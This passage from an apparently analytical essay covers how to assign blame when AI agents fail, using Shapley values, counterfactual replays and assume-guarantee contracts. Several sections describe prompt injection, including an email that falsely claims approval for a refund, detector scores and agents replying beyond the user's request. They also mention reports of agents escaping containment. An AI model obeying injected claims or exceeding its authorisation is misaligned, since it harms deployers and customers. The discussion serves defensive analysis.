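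The Shapley value, from game theory, does produce shares. The investigator imagines a system with every fault corrected, puts the faults back one at a time, and charges the failure to the fault that brings it about. The Shapley value of a fault is its average charge over all possible orders. In the surgical example there are two orders:

- If the laser fault comes back first, nothing happens until the coordinator's fault returns, so the coordinator is charged 1.
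- If the coordinator's fault comes back first, the laser controller is charged 1.

Each therefore gets one half. Two other cases show how the measures differ. In one, either of two faults would have caused the failure on its own. The other is adapted from an example by Datta and colleagues. A user accepts a website's security key if at least two of three notaries vouch for it, and all three vouch for a false key.

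| Failure | Culprit sets | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure required both faults (laser controller and coordinator) | each fault alone | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Either fault would have been enough | both faults together | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Any two of three false notaries would have been enough | each pair of notaries | 1/2 each | 1/3 each |

A degree of responsibility measures how close a party was to being able to prevent the failure by itself. A Shapley value measures the average contribution of a party's fault to the failure across the possible combinations with other faults. The Shapley value is the same in the first two rows, even though fixing one component would have prevented the first failure and preventing the second required fixing both. An investigator who reports only Shapley values omits this difference.

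The shares also depend on how the investigator counts components. Suppose the laser controller consists of two parts from the same company, and the fire risk required a fault in each of them and in the coordinator. If the investigator counts the two parts separately, each of the three faults has a Shapley value of one third, so the laser company's share rises from one half to two thirds even though the accident is the same. The parties can avoid this by agreeing in advance to calculate shares per company.

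Neither number measures how serious a departure was, how easily the party could have avoided it, or what the party knew. A court may consider all three when it apportions damages. A half share for the coordinator means only that its fault and the laser controller's were equally necessary.

Shapley values are also hard to compute for systems with many parts. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the number of combinations to evaluate has kept published Shapley experiments to 1,000 agents or fewer. The paper uses a variant of the Shapley value for very large groups to handle more than a thousand times as many agents. The 1,000-agent limit matters little for most investigations, because only the faulty components need a share of the blame.

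### Replacing an AI agent with a correct one

A ventilator controller has exactly one correct output for each input, but an AI agent usually has many, so "replace it with a correct one" doesn't specify a single replacement for the agent.

Suppose a travel agency uses one agent to book flights and another to book hotels for a trip that must cost no more than €600. The flight agent may spend up to €400 and the hotel agent up to €200. Four flights and four hotels are available within these limits, but the flight agent spends €430 and the hotel agent €250. Both agents are faulty, and the trip costs €680.

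| Replaced | Prices a correct agent could have chosen | Cost of the trip | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| hotel agent | €120, €140, €160, €190 | €550, €570, €590, €620 | 3/4 |
| flight agent | €340, €370, €385, €400 | €590, €620, €635, €650 | 1/4 |
| both | any of 16 combinations | at most €590 | 1 |

If the investigator requires p = 1, the only culprit set contains both agents. If any p above 0 is enough, each agent is a contributory cause by itself.

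The value p counts possible traces, so it equals a probability only if a correct agent would choose every option equally often. Wang and colleagues describe p as a measure of likelihood, but the table doesn't establish that the hotel agent matters three times as much as the flight agent. A correct flight agent would have kept the trip within budget every time if it always took the cheapest fare, and never if it always took the most expensive fare allowed. The investigator therefore has to specify how the correct agent would choose, much as *AUDITA* requires a declared reference policy.

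Most researchers who test causes in agent runs keep the same agent and change one of its steps. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose three small edits to each step of a failed run. They counted a step as causally responsible if at least one edit turned the failure into a success. This criterion resembles the p > 0 test. The edits repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%, on four benchmarks.

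That figure is weaker evidence about causes than it looks. Bonagiri and colleagues reran the edited steps only on the programming benchmark, which accounts for 201 of the repairs. On the arithmetic, search and medical browsing tasks, they used a model to predict the outcome. On the programming benchmark, having the model revise its whole answer repaired 80.3% of failures, against 41.2% for the targeted edits. A failure can therefore be repaired without looking for the faulty step.

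### Separating a repair from a lucky second try

Language models rarely behave identically twice, so an agent may succeed on a second attempt even if nobody corrects anything. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measure this effect and subtract it. Their agents issue refunds, handle product recalls and correct stock records in the simulated back office of an online shop. The simulator can restore the exact state before any step.

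A second model reads the whole failed run, chooses one step, and proposes a replacement for the agent's action at that step. The original agent then continues from there five times. As a placebo, Canale and Soulis replay the agent's own action at the same step, also five times. The score is the success rate after the replacement minus the success rate after the placebo.

The researchers tested 13 models on 62 failures. They chose failures that recurred consistently, meaning that the agent succeeded at most 20% of the time when restarted from its first irreversible action. The best model, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 percentage points, but no difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. As a placebo, the researchers picked a step at random and replayed the original action, and the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without this placebo, a useless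 diagnosis would have seemed to repair more than a quarter of the failures.

One run ended with a missing or incomplete email to a customer about compensation for late deliveries. The models disagreed about where to intervene:

| Step changed | Replacement | Success after correction | Success after placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | send a corrected email (seven models) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 34 | look up an order (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
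| 42 | refund a different amount (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The first two corrections both helped, though they were nine steps apart. The last one made things worse than leaving the agent alone. Canale and Soulis stress that a repair can work without identifying the root cause. For example, an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40 can succeed if someone corrects either step. In five of the 62 failures, no model's correction worked, perhaps because these failures combined several independent mistakes that no single action could fix.

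The diagnoses also vary. When Canale and Soulis asked GPT-6 Luna to diagnose the same failures again, it chose the same step in only 74% of them. Their test covers one simulated business, and 41 of the 62 failures came from a single small model. The size of the placebo effect also differs between settings. Canale and Soulis cite a study by Luan and colleagues in which unguided reruns repaired only 6.9% of failures.

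### Shares from repeated runs

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses repeated runs to calculate each step's share of the blame when a single agent fails. The basic test keeps everything before a step fixed, lets the same model choose that step again, and runs the agent to the end many times. If the failure becomes less common, the step contributed to it.

Shah identifies a flaw in this test. Choosing one step again also means choosing all the later steps again, so a harmless early step can appear important because the decisive later step has changed as well. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a new choice still clearly reduces the failure rate. This step is the last opportunity to avoid the failure, and it may come well after the first error.

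The test is also misleading when a failure requires two mistakes together, as in the surgical example. Correcting either mistake prevents the failure, so each appears fully responsible. Shah addresses this by estimating Shapley values from many runs with different combinations of steps held fixed. In an artificial model where two steps had to go wrong together, the estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and almost zero for an irrelevant third step. The true value for each of the two was 0.455 rather than one half because the failure still occurred 9% of the time when the model chose both steps again.

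Shah validated the estimates only on artificial models with known answers. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also combines Shapley values with causal inference, but it works from existing logs, so it cannot check an estimate by changing a step and running the agent again.

Most of these experiments change only what the agent did, so they cannot divide fault between the agent and its environment. Shah's software can also replace a tool's reply. Suppose a customer's message contains a prompt injection that leads an agent to issue a refund. Replacing the agent's decision to obey the injection prevents the refund, and removing the injection probably does too. An investigator who has replayed both changes still needs a contract to determine which side had a duty to behave differently.

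### Whether a replay starts from the same place

A counterfactual replay is informative only if everything before the changed step matches the original run. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) tested this on 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. Liu and Lu reran the recorded code without calling a language model, which removed the largest source of variation.

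Liu and Lu first replayed the 71 runs with settings reconstructed from the records, and only 42 replays matched the original in printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random-number generator before every interaction raised this to 68. Most of the mismatches were harmless differences in text about expired login tokens. When Liu and Lu compared only the databases and test results, 66 replays matched with the reconstructed settings and 70 with the resets before every interaction.

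A replay that passes all these checks can still differ from the original run in ways that matter later. In one run, both methods reproduced the original output, database and test result, but they left different login tokens in use. In one reconstruction, the program could still add a playlist with a particular token after logging out, but in the other, the app rejected that token. An investigator who tested a correction from that point could see it succeed or fail because of the token and draw the wrong conclusion about the agent. Liu and Lu did not measure how often this happens, and they used an old version of AppWorld with runs from a 2024 model.

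Outside a simulator, the investigator usually cannot restore the earlier state. A hotel will not reset its bookings so that someone can test an agent again, and Shah excludes real tools with side effects for this reason. The investigator can simulate the hotel, but then the result depends on how faithfully the simulation reproduces it. Otherwise, the investigator can only reconstruct events from the contracts, as Wang and colleagues do, with p covering every action that a correct agent might have taken.

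## Where an AI agent differs from a software component

Companies use AI agents for work they can't fully specify in advance. Customers change their minds, web pages move and tools fail, and companies expect an agent to notice when something unexpected happens and then stop or ask. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that its models should fill in missing details while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. An ordinary assume-guarantee contract requires none of this, because once an assumption fails, the verdict is "not in force" whatever the component does next.

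### What an agent owes after an assumption fails

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the problem with a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If a 101st plane turns up, the system can stop serving all of them and still satisfy its specification. Programs that generate controllers automatically from a contract can produce this behaviour, because any response, useful or not, satisfies the contract once the assumption is broken.

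Bloem and colleagues want a system to meet four goals. It should keep its guarantee when the assumption holds, which is all the plain rule requires. When the assumption fails, it should keep as much of the guarantee as possible. It should keep trying even when success depends on how the environment behaves. And it should help the environment meet the assumption, rather than make the assumption fail to escape its own guarantee.

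An investigator can't tell from a trace how hard an agent tried, so "do your best" is a poor contract clause. To make a fallback checkable, the contract must specify what the agent must still do after a given kind of failure. It can, for example, allow a fixed number of failures. A "k-resilient" system must keep its guarantee if the environment breaks the assumption no more than k times between quiet periods, provided those periods are long enough for the system to recover. With k = 2, a travel agent would still have to book correctly after two errors from the listings tool, and only a third error before the next quiet period would excuse it.

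Another way is to make the permitted damage depend on the size of the violation. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes "robust contracts" of this kind for AI agents. If the environment departs from the assumption by no more than a tolerance ε, the agent may depart from its guarantee only in proportion. *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2025) uses a related idea for physical systems, where the assumption is the largest disturbance a component can tolerate while still meeting its specification.

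Robust contracts need a way to measure distance. This is easy for voltages and sums of money, but Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a suitable measure for meaning. Counting the words that differ between two emails would not work, because changing one word can reverse the action required, and the same request can be written in almost entirely different words.

### A contract for an implausible tool result

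The online shop's $5,000 refund on a $50 order shows what a robust contract can add. Under the ordinary contract, the agent is not at fault because the policy service gave it a wrong limit of $5,000, even though the agent could see that the customer had paid only $50.

Let L be the limit that the service returns, T the limit that the shop's rules really allow, and V the price the customer paid. The agent sees L and V but not T. A better contract would read as follows:

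| Reply from the policy service | What the agent must do | Most the shop can overpay |
|---|---|---|
| L is correct and no higher than V | refund no more than L | nothing |
| L is too high by ε, but no higher than V | refund no more than L | ε |
| L is higher than V, missing or unreadable | refund nothing and ask a person | nothing |

The agent can't tell the first two rows apart, so its duty is the same in both. The second row provides robustness, since an error of ε in the reply costs the shop at most ε. That limit alone would still permit an overpayment of $4,950 if the reply were wrong by $4,950, so the third row sets a cut-off based on something the agent can see.

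The cut-off refers to an event on the trace, so it is easier to check than a requirement such as "The agent must notice implausible limits". An agent might notice and pay anyway, or stop for an unrelated reason. However, the cut-off clause catches only errors that somebody foresaw. If the service returns $49 for an order on which the shop's rules allow no refund, the clause does not stop the agent from paying $49. It will also stop some proper payments, for example when the shop owes a customer compensation on top of the price.

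Adding the clause can also change who looks responsible. Without it, only the service is faulty, and a correct limit of $50 would have prevented the loss. If the clause makes the agent faulty too, Wang and colleagues' method would blame the agent alone, as in the double booking, because it assumes that the agent would pay $5,000 even after receiving a correct limit. An investigator who works with fallback duties should replay the agent with the correct reply if possible, and otherwise report both breaches without ranking them.

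The parties also need to write the fallback before anything goes wrong. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, study how to revise a contract after the environment has broken an assumption. One of their examples is an arbiter, which decides which of two devices may use a shared connection on a chip. Its contract assumes that nobody ever locks the connection, and one of its guarantees is that no device gets access during a lock. Then somebody locks it. An earlier method repaired the contract by deleting both the assumption and that guarantee. But at least two milder assumptions fit the same event and allow the arbiter to keep every guarantee:

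- Whoever locks the connection always unlocks it again eventually.
- Nobody locks the connection while a device has access to it.

Georgescu and colleagues propose criteria for preferring some repairs over others, such as how much of the original contract survives. These criteria are useful to an engineer who wants a better controller, but an investigator can't use them to determine what the parties would have agreed to. As with the boundary, a party that chooses the repair after an incident can pick whichever one clears it of blame.

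Bensalem and colleagues cite a study in which leading models failed to detect 12.24% of requests that fell outside their permitted subject, and 70.72% when the researchers disguised the requests. The study tested requests from users rather than false replies from tools, so its figures are only a rough guide to how often agents notice that a tool's reply is wrong. They suggest that a fallback that relies on the model's judgement will fail fairly often, and most often when somebody is trying to deceive the model. The cut-off in the refund contract does not rely on that judgement, because the harness can compare L with V.

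### The case for blaming the environment for a prompt injection

It can be hard to tell a false fact, such as a wrong refund limit, from a prompt injection, which gives the agent an instruction it should not follow. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The statement about approval contains no command, but whether the agent should pay depends on whether it is true.

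If the claim is false and the agent pays, one view is that the environment broke an assumption of honest input. The best argument for this view is that no agent could guarantee correct behavior without that assumption. An attacker can make any false statement that would justify the action if it were true, and the agent often has no evidence at that moment to distinguish it from a true one. If the agent rejects all such statements, it also rejects the true ones. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally, without a proof, that every fixed rule either lets some attacks through or blocks some legitimate requests.

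It still gives the same result as the formal test for the travel contract, which failed when two hotels could send identical listings. A genuine approval and a forged one can also have identical wording. A contract that requires the agent to act on every genuine approval and on no forged one therefore fails the test, and the drafter is at fault for including that requirement.

The design of language models supports the same conclusion. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack in which a database runs commands hidden in its data. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database can treat instructions and data differently. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far, whatever its source. He therefore calls these models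 "inherently confusable" and says that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely.

Filters don't make the duty to recognise deception workable either. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 4,200 pairs of work emails, with the two emails in each pair differing by one clause. One email in each pair claimed an authority that the user had not given, for instance by saying that company policy had already authorised the assistant to reply. Two of Meta's injection detectors, which examined only the email, scored between 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the two kinds apart, where guessing would score 0.5.

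### The case for blaming the agent

The opposite view is that the agent broke a duty to distrust what it reads. Suppliers have known about prompt injection since 2022, so they can't reasonably assume that emails contain no malicious instructions. The attacker also needed the agent to make the payment, and the agent could have refused, checked or asked first.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, August 2026) gives this view a theoretical basis. Burgess wrote it after reports of agents escaping their containment and gaining unauthorised access to other systems. The paper applies Promise Theory, a way of analysing cooperation among independent actors, whose central principle is that no actor can promise anything on another's behalf. A provider can offer a service, but only the receiver can decide whether to use it. Burgess derives the "Downstream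 Principle" from this, which makes the receiver responsible for what it accepts.

Burgess then applies the principle to each step in an agent's work. He uses "AI agent" to mean the software that coordinates the model and the tools, which is roughly the harness. The model returns text and suggests tool calls. The harness decides whether to carry them out, so it is responsible for any call it makes, even if the model's suggestion was inappropriate. When a tool returns a result, the harness again decides whether to accept it, and has a duty to reject it if it is false.

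This responsibility has limits. A tool's provider is still responsible for serious bugs and for failing to make its best effort to deliver what it advertised. The agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent, and the end user is responsible for choosing to use the whole arrangement.

Burgess argues persuasively that the harness has a choice. A harness that carries out every suggestion from the model has still accepted each one, and the company that built it could have added checks. But taken literally, the Downstream Principle removes the assumption from the contract and leaves a guarantee that no useful component can satisfy. The exceptions partly restore the assumption, but they leave it unclear who is responsible when a tool lies. Such a tool is not making its best effort, so its provider seems to be responsible for the same false result that the agent had a duty to reject. Burgess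 expects many investigations to end in a compromise among several parties instead of identifying a single culprit.

Before choosing between the two views, an investigator should check whether the injected text changed what the agent did. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this with their paired emails. In one condition, the user asked the agent only to summarise messages, so it should not have replied to any. An agent based on Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority, but also to 49.8% of the neutral ones. The false claim probably didn't cause most of the replies to emails that contained it, because the agent was exceeding its instructions anyway. An investigator who found the claim in the log might wrongly excuse the agent.

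The same experiment suggests that training an agent to be suspicious has limits. A version of the model that Meta had trained to resist prompt injection replied to 88.2% of the emails that claimed authority and 85.1% of the neutral ones. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training taught it to ignore typical attack wording but not to respect the limits of the user's request. Both models are older and smaller than the leading ones, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that a later OpenAI model resisted direct attacks better than its predecessors.

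### Limiting what outside text can do

The best repair is to limit what the agent can do in response to outside text, rather than rely on it to recognise deception. David C recommends ordinary software controls on the agent's actions and cites a rule that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose information it is processing. TechRepublic likewise advises that code check each tool call against the user's authorisation and that a person approve payments and destructive actions.

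For the travel refund, the contract could guarantee that the agent pays only if the company's approval system contains the head's approval. It would assume that only the head can enter one. The verdicts then become clear:

| Event | Verdict on the agent |
|---|---|
| The email claims an approval, the system has none, and the agent pays | broken |
| An intruder enters a false approval in the system, and the agent pays | not in force |
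| The head approves by email only, and the agent refuses to pay | kept |

This contract draws on both views by requiring the agent to distrust the email but allowing it to trust the approval system. Someone runs that system and can be held responsible for it, whereas nobody can be held responsible for the honesty of every email. Many deployments have no equivalent system. According to *Agents of Chaos*, current agent systems lack the verifiable identity and reliable authentication that accountability depends on.

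The contract's practical drawback appears in the last row of the table, where the agent refuses a genuine approval because it arrived by the wrong route, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument predicts. The contract also doesn't cover harm an agent does through words alone, which accounted for much of what got past ContrAgent in its injection tests.

The drawback for attribution is that the verdict no longer answers the original question. A broken contract shows that the harness let an unauthorised payment through, but not whether the model should have recognised the email as deceptive. It also doesn't hold the attacker responsible, because the attacker was never party to the contract. Blame tends to fall on whoever set the permissions, usually the deployer or the harness company, rather than the model company.

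That may be the wrong incentive. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the idea, from the economics of accident law, that liability should fall on the party that can reduce the expected harm most cheaply. If several parties can each reduce it, exempting any of them encourages that party to invest too little. The deployer can usually restrict payments cheaply, but only the model company can train a model to resist attacks. Drafters could therefore give the deployer the duty to restrict payments, and have the model company promise that the model will obey injected text in no more than a stated share of agreed tests. Because that promise covers many runs, no single incident can break it.

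### Promises that hold at a rate

Much of what suppliers can promise about a language model takes this form. Suppose a supplier promises that its agent will succeed at 99% of tasks. Over 1,000 tasks, an agent that keeps this promise will fail about 10 times. If the failures are independent, the number will vary by chance as follows:

| Failures in 1,000 tasks | Chance of at least this many if the promise is kept |
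|---|---|
| 10 | 54% |
| 15 | 8% |
| 20 | 0.3% |

One failure is therefore no evidence of a breach, and 15 are weak evidence. Twenty are strong evidence, because they would happen by chance only about 0.3% of the time. Even then, nobody can tell which failures were the extra ones. If 20 occurred where the promise allowed 10, any particular failure is as likely to be permitted as extra.

Small customers will rarely have enough data to prove a breach. An agent that fails at the promised rate of 1% will still fail at least three times in 100 tasks about 8% of the time, so a shop that sees three failures can conclude very little.

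Researchers began adapting contracts to probabilities well before language models existed, for example in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008). Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, offers a version for AI agents. It separates hard rules, which an agent must never break, from soft rules, which it may break briefly. A ban on leaking personal data is a hard rule, and a requirement to keep a professional tone is a soft one. An agent "(p, δ, k)-satisfies" its contract over a session of a given length if two conditions hold, provided that the session starts in a permitted state:

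- With probability at least p, the agent follows every hard rule at every step.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules that the agent follows drops below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps, and before the session ends.

Suppose there are ten soft rules, with p = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and k = 3. If the agent follows only eight of them at step 4, it must follow at least nine by step 7. If it takes until step 8, it fails that session but still satisfies the contract if at least 95% of sessions succeed.

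The parameter k matters because small lapses add up. An agent that follows all the rules at each step with a probability of 0.99 has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without a lapse. If it corrects 95% of its lapses in time, the chance that none goes uncorrected is at least

1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.95

This calculation assumes that lapses are independent. It also applies only to lapses an agent can put right. An agent can apologise for a rude message, but it may not be able to recover a payment.

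### What the tests of Agent Behavioral Contracts found

Bhardwaj, who works at the consulting firm Accenture and has a patent pending on the method, tested it in 1,980 sessions. In the main experiment, seven models played a financial adviser in six-turn conversations. Each model had 30 sessions with the contract in its prompt and a program enforcing it, and 30 without either. GPT-4o-mini judged every turn against the same 12 rules.

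With the contract, the models followed between 88% and 100% of the hard rules on average. This average differs from p, which counts whole sessions without a single hard violation. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 94.6% of the hard rules but averaged 1.93 hard violations per session, so the share of its sessions without any could be far below 94.6%. The contract significantly improved compliance with the hard rules for only two of the seven models, by 3.2 and 4.5 percentage points.

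In the headline result, sessions with the contract had 5.2 to 6.8 violations of soft rules on average, compared with 0 to 0.3 without it. Bhardwaj interprets this as a "transparency effect", in which contracts reveal violations that would otherwise go unseen. This is doubtful because the same judge applied the same rules to both sets of sessions, so it should have found hidden violations in the sessions without a contract too. The figures fit equally well with the contract making agents break more soft rules, or with an unnoticed difference in the scoring.

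During the experiment, the content filter on Microsoft's cloud platform, which hosted the models, at first blocked 40% to 60% of the legitimate sessions. Phrases that the contract had put into the prompt, such as "prohibited" and "violated constraints", set off the filter. Bhardwaj switched to a less restrictive filter and softened the wording. Without a record of the filter's decisions, an investigator could easily have blamed the models for the missing replies.

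### Adding up the parts of a system

When each part of a system meets its contract at some rate, the integrator needs a rate for the whole system. Bensalem and colleagues calculate one for a system with three layers of checks, in which each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. In their example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, offer water where needed and not disturb anyone who is resting. The first layer checks the robot's plan against the instructions and the care home's policies. The second checks whether the robot has approval to act in the current conditions, and blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way there. The third controls speed and force while the robot moves.

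If the layers keep their guarantees with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

P(all three hold) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If each of the three layers succeeds with probability 0.99, all three succeed with probability at least 0.97. Each layer fails with probability 0.01, and the chance that at least one fails can't exceed the sum of these probabilities, 0.03. This is true whether or not the layers' failures are related.

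Bensalem and colleagues also give illustrative figures of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, for which the bound is 0.77. They propose a tighter bound that adds the probabilities of two layers failing together. With their figures it gives 0.830, which can't be a lower bound because they calculate the exact value as 0.826. For three layers the formula gives an upper bound, so a company that relied on it would overstate how safe its system was.

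The bound cannot be higher than the weakest layer's rate. If the second layer's rate falls from 0.99 to 0.90, the bound falls from 0.97 to 0.88, and it would reach only 0.90 even if the other two layers never failed. Every rate must therefore be accurate, but rates for AI agents are hard to measure. Bensalem and colleagues point out that each step in an agent's run depends on what came before, which violates the independence assumption behind the usual statistical methods.

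### Drift and shared models

The rates can also change when a deployer switches to a new model version or its customers start asking for different things. Bensalem and colleagues note that switching versions means measuring every rate again.

A total can hide this kind of change. Suppose an agent fails twice in its first 500 tasks and 13 times in the next 500. If the contract promises 99% success, 15 failures in 1,000 tasks is unremarkable. But at a 1% failure rate, the probability of 13 or more failures in 500 tasks is only about 0.002, so the agent has probably become worse. An investigator should count failures separately for each version of the model, prompt and tools. They should also fix the periods in advance, since searching through enough periods will turn up a bad one by luck.

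Agents can also drift within a single session. Bhardwaj measures this with a score that combines the share of rules an agent breaks with changes in the mix of actions it takes. In his theory, the score settles at α/γ, where α is the rate at which the agent drifts and γ is the rate at which corrections pull it back. He tested this in 12-turn conversations. GPT-5.2's score stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then climbed to 0.169 by the twelfth. It remained below the contract's alarm level, but it was still rising when the test ended, so the test is poor evidence that the score settles.

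The effect of a shared model depends on how the agents work together. Bhardwaj warns that if agents in a chain run on the same model, multiplying their success rates may overstate the reliability of the chain. Bensalem and colleagues say that shared failures make their bounds too pessimistic. For a chain in which every agent must succeed, the arithmetic mostly supports Bensalem and colleagues. Take two agents that each succeed 99% of the time:

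| How their failures are related | The chain succeeds |
|---|---|
| They always fail on the same tasks | 99% |
| Their failures are independent | 98.01% |
| They never fail on the same task | 98% |

Multiplying the rates gives 98.01%, which can overstate the chain's reliability by at most 0.01 percentage points. Bhardwaj's warning matters more when the rates don't hold in the chain. For instance, the second agent may have scored 99% on ordinary text but do worse on text the first agent writes.

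Sharing a model seriously weakens one agent's ability to catch another's mistakes. If a worker makes an error in 1% of tasks and a checker independently misses 1% of errors, one task in 10,000 goes wrong unnoticed. If both run on the same model and the checker misses every error the worker makes, the figure is one in 100. Bensalem and colleagues suggest using different models for different layers, but they note that leading models are trained on much of the same data and may still share weaknesses. A check that does not use a language model, such as a fixed cap on payments, avoids this problem.

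A shared model also weakens the evidence from counting failures. If one flaw in the model causes 20 failures in an afternoon, they are closer to one event than to 20, so the probability of 0.003 no longer applies.

The best way to fix these problems is to separate the rules for each run from the promised failure rate. The contract sets fixed rules, such as "never refund more than the limit", that apply to every run and that a single trace can violate. A separate clause states how often the supplier may let the agent break these rules, for which version, over how many tasks, and how to count failures with a common cause.

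The drawback is that an agent can then be at fault for an incident even though its supplier kept its promise. If the agent refunds $60 against a limit of $42, it has broken its contract on that trace. Its supplier may still have kept a promise of 99% compliance, because the refund could be one of the 10 failures in 1,000 that the promise allows. The deployer accepted those failures when it bought the agent on those terms, and it could have limited their cost with a cap on payments.

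## When the contract is wrong, vague or incomplete

A bad contract can lead to the wrong attribution even when the record of what happened is perfect. The contract may contain a mistake, or its guarantees may be too weak to rule out the fault. An investigator who considers only the component and its environment will then blame one of them for the contract writer's error, or find neither at fault.

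### Mistakes in the contract itself

Programmers write contracts as code, so contracts can have bugs. In *Correct Blame for Contracts*, Dimoulas, Findler and colleagues (2011) propose that blaming a party is fair only if that party controlled the flow of the offending value into the check that failed.

In the simplest example, a client gives a server a function f, which returns whatever number it receives. The contract allows f to receive only positive numbers, and the server obeys by passing it 42. But the contract also checks the server's result by calling f with 0. This breaks the contract's own rule, although neither the client nor the server made the call.

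Dimoulas and colleagues compare three ways of handling this:

| Rule | Treatment of the contract's own code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| lax | trusts it and does not check it | no error, and the program returns 42 |
| picky | checks it, but attributes its calls to the client or the server | the server gets the blame |
| indy | checks it as an independent party | the contract gets the blame |

The lax and indy rules provably always pass the test, but the picky rule fails it on at least one program. The lax rule passes partly because it doesn't detect the problem. The indy rule passes while still detecting an error in exactly the same programs as the picky rule.

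The same mistake is possible with an AI agent. Suppose a contract allows the refund agent one query to the policy service per refund, and the program that checks the contract sends a second query to confirm the limit. The log shows two queries. An investigator who counts them without checking the sender of each will wrongly find the agent at fault.

Someone must still be held responsible for a faulty contract. Dimoulas and colleagues show that the indy rule also works if the contract's code is labelled with the name of the party that supplied it. In the programming language Racket, a module usually publishes its own contract, so mistakes in that contract count against the module. The parties to an agent's contract could assign responsibility in the same way by recording who drafted each clause.

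### How blame moves towards the real fault

A component can control a bad value without having created it, so this test can blame a component that only received the value and passed it on without detecting the error.

*Does Blame Shifting Work?* (Lazarek, King and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a program that lists the prime numbers. The contract for one part, "primes", requires every number in the list to be prime. "Primes" gets the list from "sieve", which uses "sift" to remove the multiples of each number. A bug in "sift" leaves some multiples in, so the second number in the list is 4.

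| Contracts in place | Who gets the blame |
|---|---|
| primes promises prime numbers, sieve promises nothing, and sift promises only some sequence | primes |
| sieve also promises that no number is divisible by an earlier one | sieve |
| sift also promises to remove every multiple of the number it receives | sift |

At first, primes gets the blame because its guarantee is the most precise. Adding a vague guarantee to sieve, such as that it returns only whole numbers, would not shift the blame, because 4 is a whole number.

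Lazarek and colleagues tested whether sharpening contracts in this way generally leads to the bug. They took seven Racket programs and made 228 faulty versions, each with one small error, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. Each part of a program could have no contract, one that checked only the type of data, or one that described the correct result as fully as the researchers could manage. Each search began with a random mix of these options that had already detected a problem. A simulated programmer then sharpened the contract of whichever part was blamed and reran the program, until no sharper contract was available.

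Blame ended on the faulty part in 43,469 of 43,745 searches (99.4%). All 276 failures came from one program, which draws maps for a game. Several of its parts take numbers from one shared sequence. In a simplified version, the sequence is 1, 2, 3, 30. The first part should take two numbers and the second part should take the next one. A bug makes the first part take three, so the second part gets 30 and passes it to a function that accepts nothing above 10. The second part is then blamed for the first part's bug, and making the contract more precise cannot change that.

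The program relied on an unwritten rule about how many numbers each part could take, and Racket's standard contracts could not express it. ContrAgent's counters could express such a rule for an AI agent, but only if somebody knew the rule existed.

The success rate is a best case because each program had a single artificial bug and the researchers knew what every part was supposed to do. Few companies specify their agents this completely.

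The experiment also showed that checking a contract can change how a program behaves. In Racket, testing whether a value belongs to a set can give that value an identification number, which may change the order in which the program later handles its data. Lazarek and colleagues had to replace some of Racket's data structures to prevent this. A contract also interfered with Bhardwaj's tests of AI agents, where its wording set off a content filter.

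### When the contract is right and when it is wrong

A more precise contract also stops the program closer to the error, so a programmer might find the bug from where the program stopped, without using blame. Lazarek, Greenman and colleagues (2021) point out in *How to Evaluate Blame for Gradual Types* that the 2020 experiment could not separate this effect from the effect of blame.

One study used gradual typing to compare blame with the location of the error as guides to the faulty module. In gradual typing, programmers declare the types of data in some modules of a program but not in others, and these declarations act as simple contracts between modules. A simulated programmer followed either the blame or the error's location to a module, declared the types there, and repeated this until it found the faulty module.

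The 2021 study covered 72,192 cases in which the declarations were right and the code was wrong. *How to Evaluate Blame for Gradual Types, Part 2* (Lazarek, Greenman and colleagues, 2023) covered 29,400 cases in which the code was right but the declared interface to a library was wrong.

| Help available to the programmer | Searches that succeeded, code wrong (2021) | Searches that succeeded, interface wrong (2023) |
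|---|---|---|
| Full checks with blame | 85–90% | nearly 90% |
| Full checks, error location only | under 80% | about 45% |
| Shallow checks with blame | 85–90% | nearly 70% |
| No type checks, only the language's own error messages | under 80% | just under 65% |

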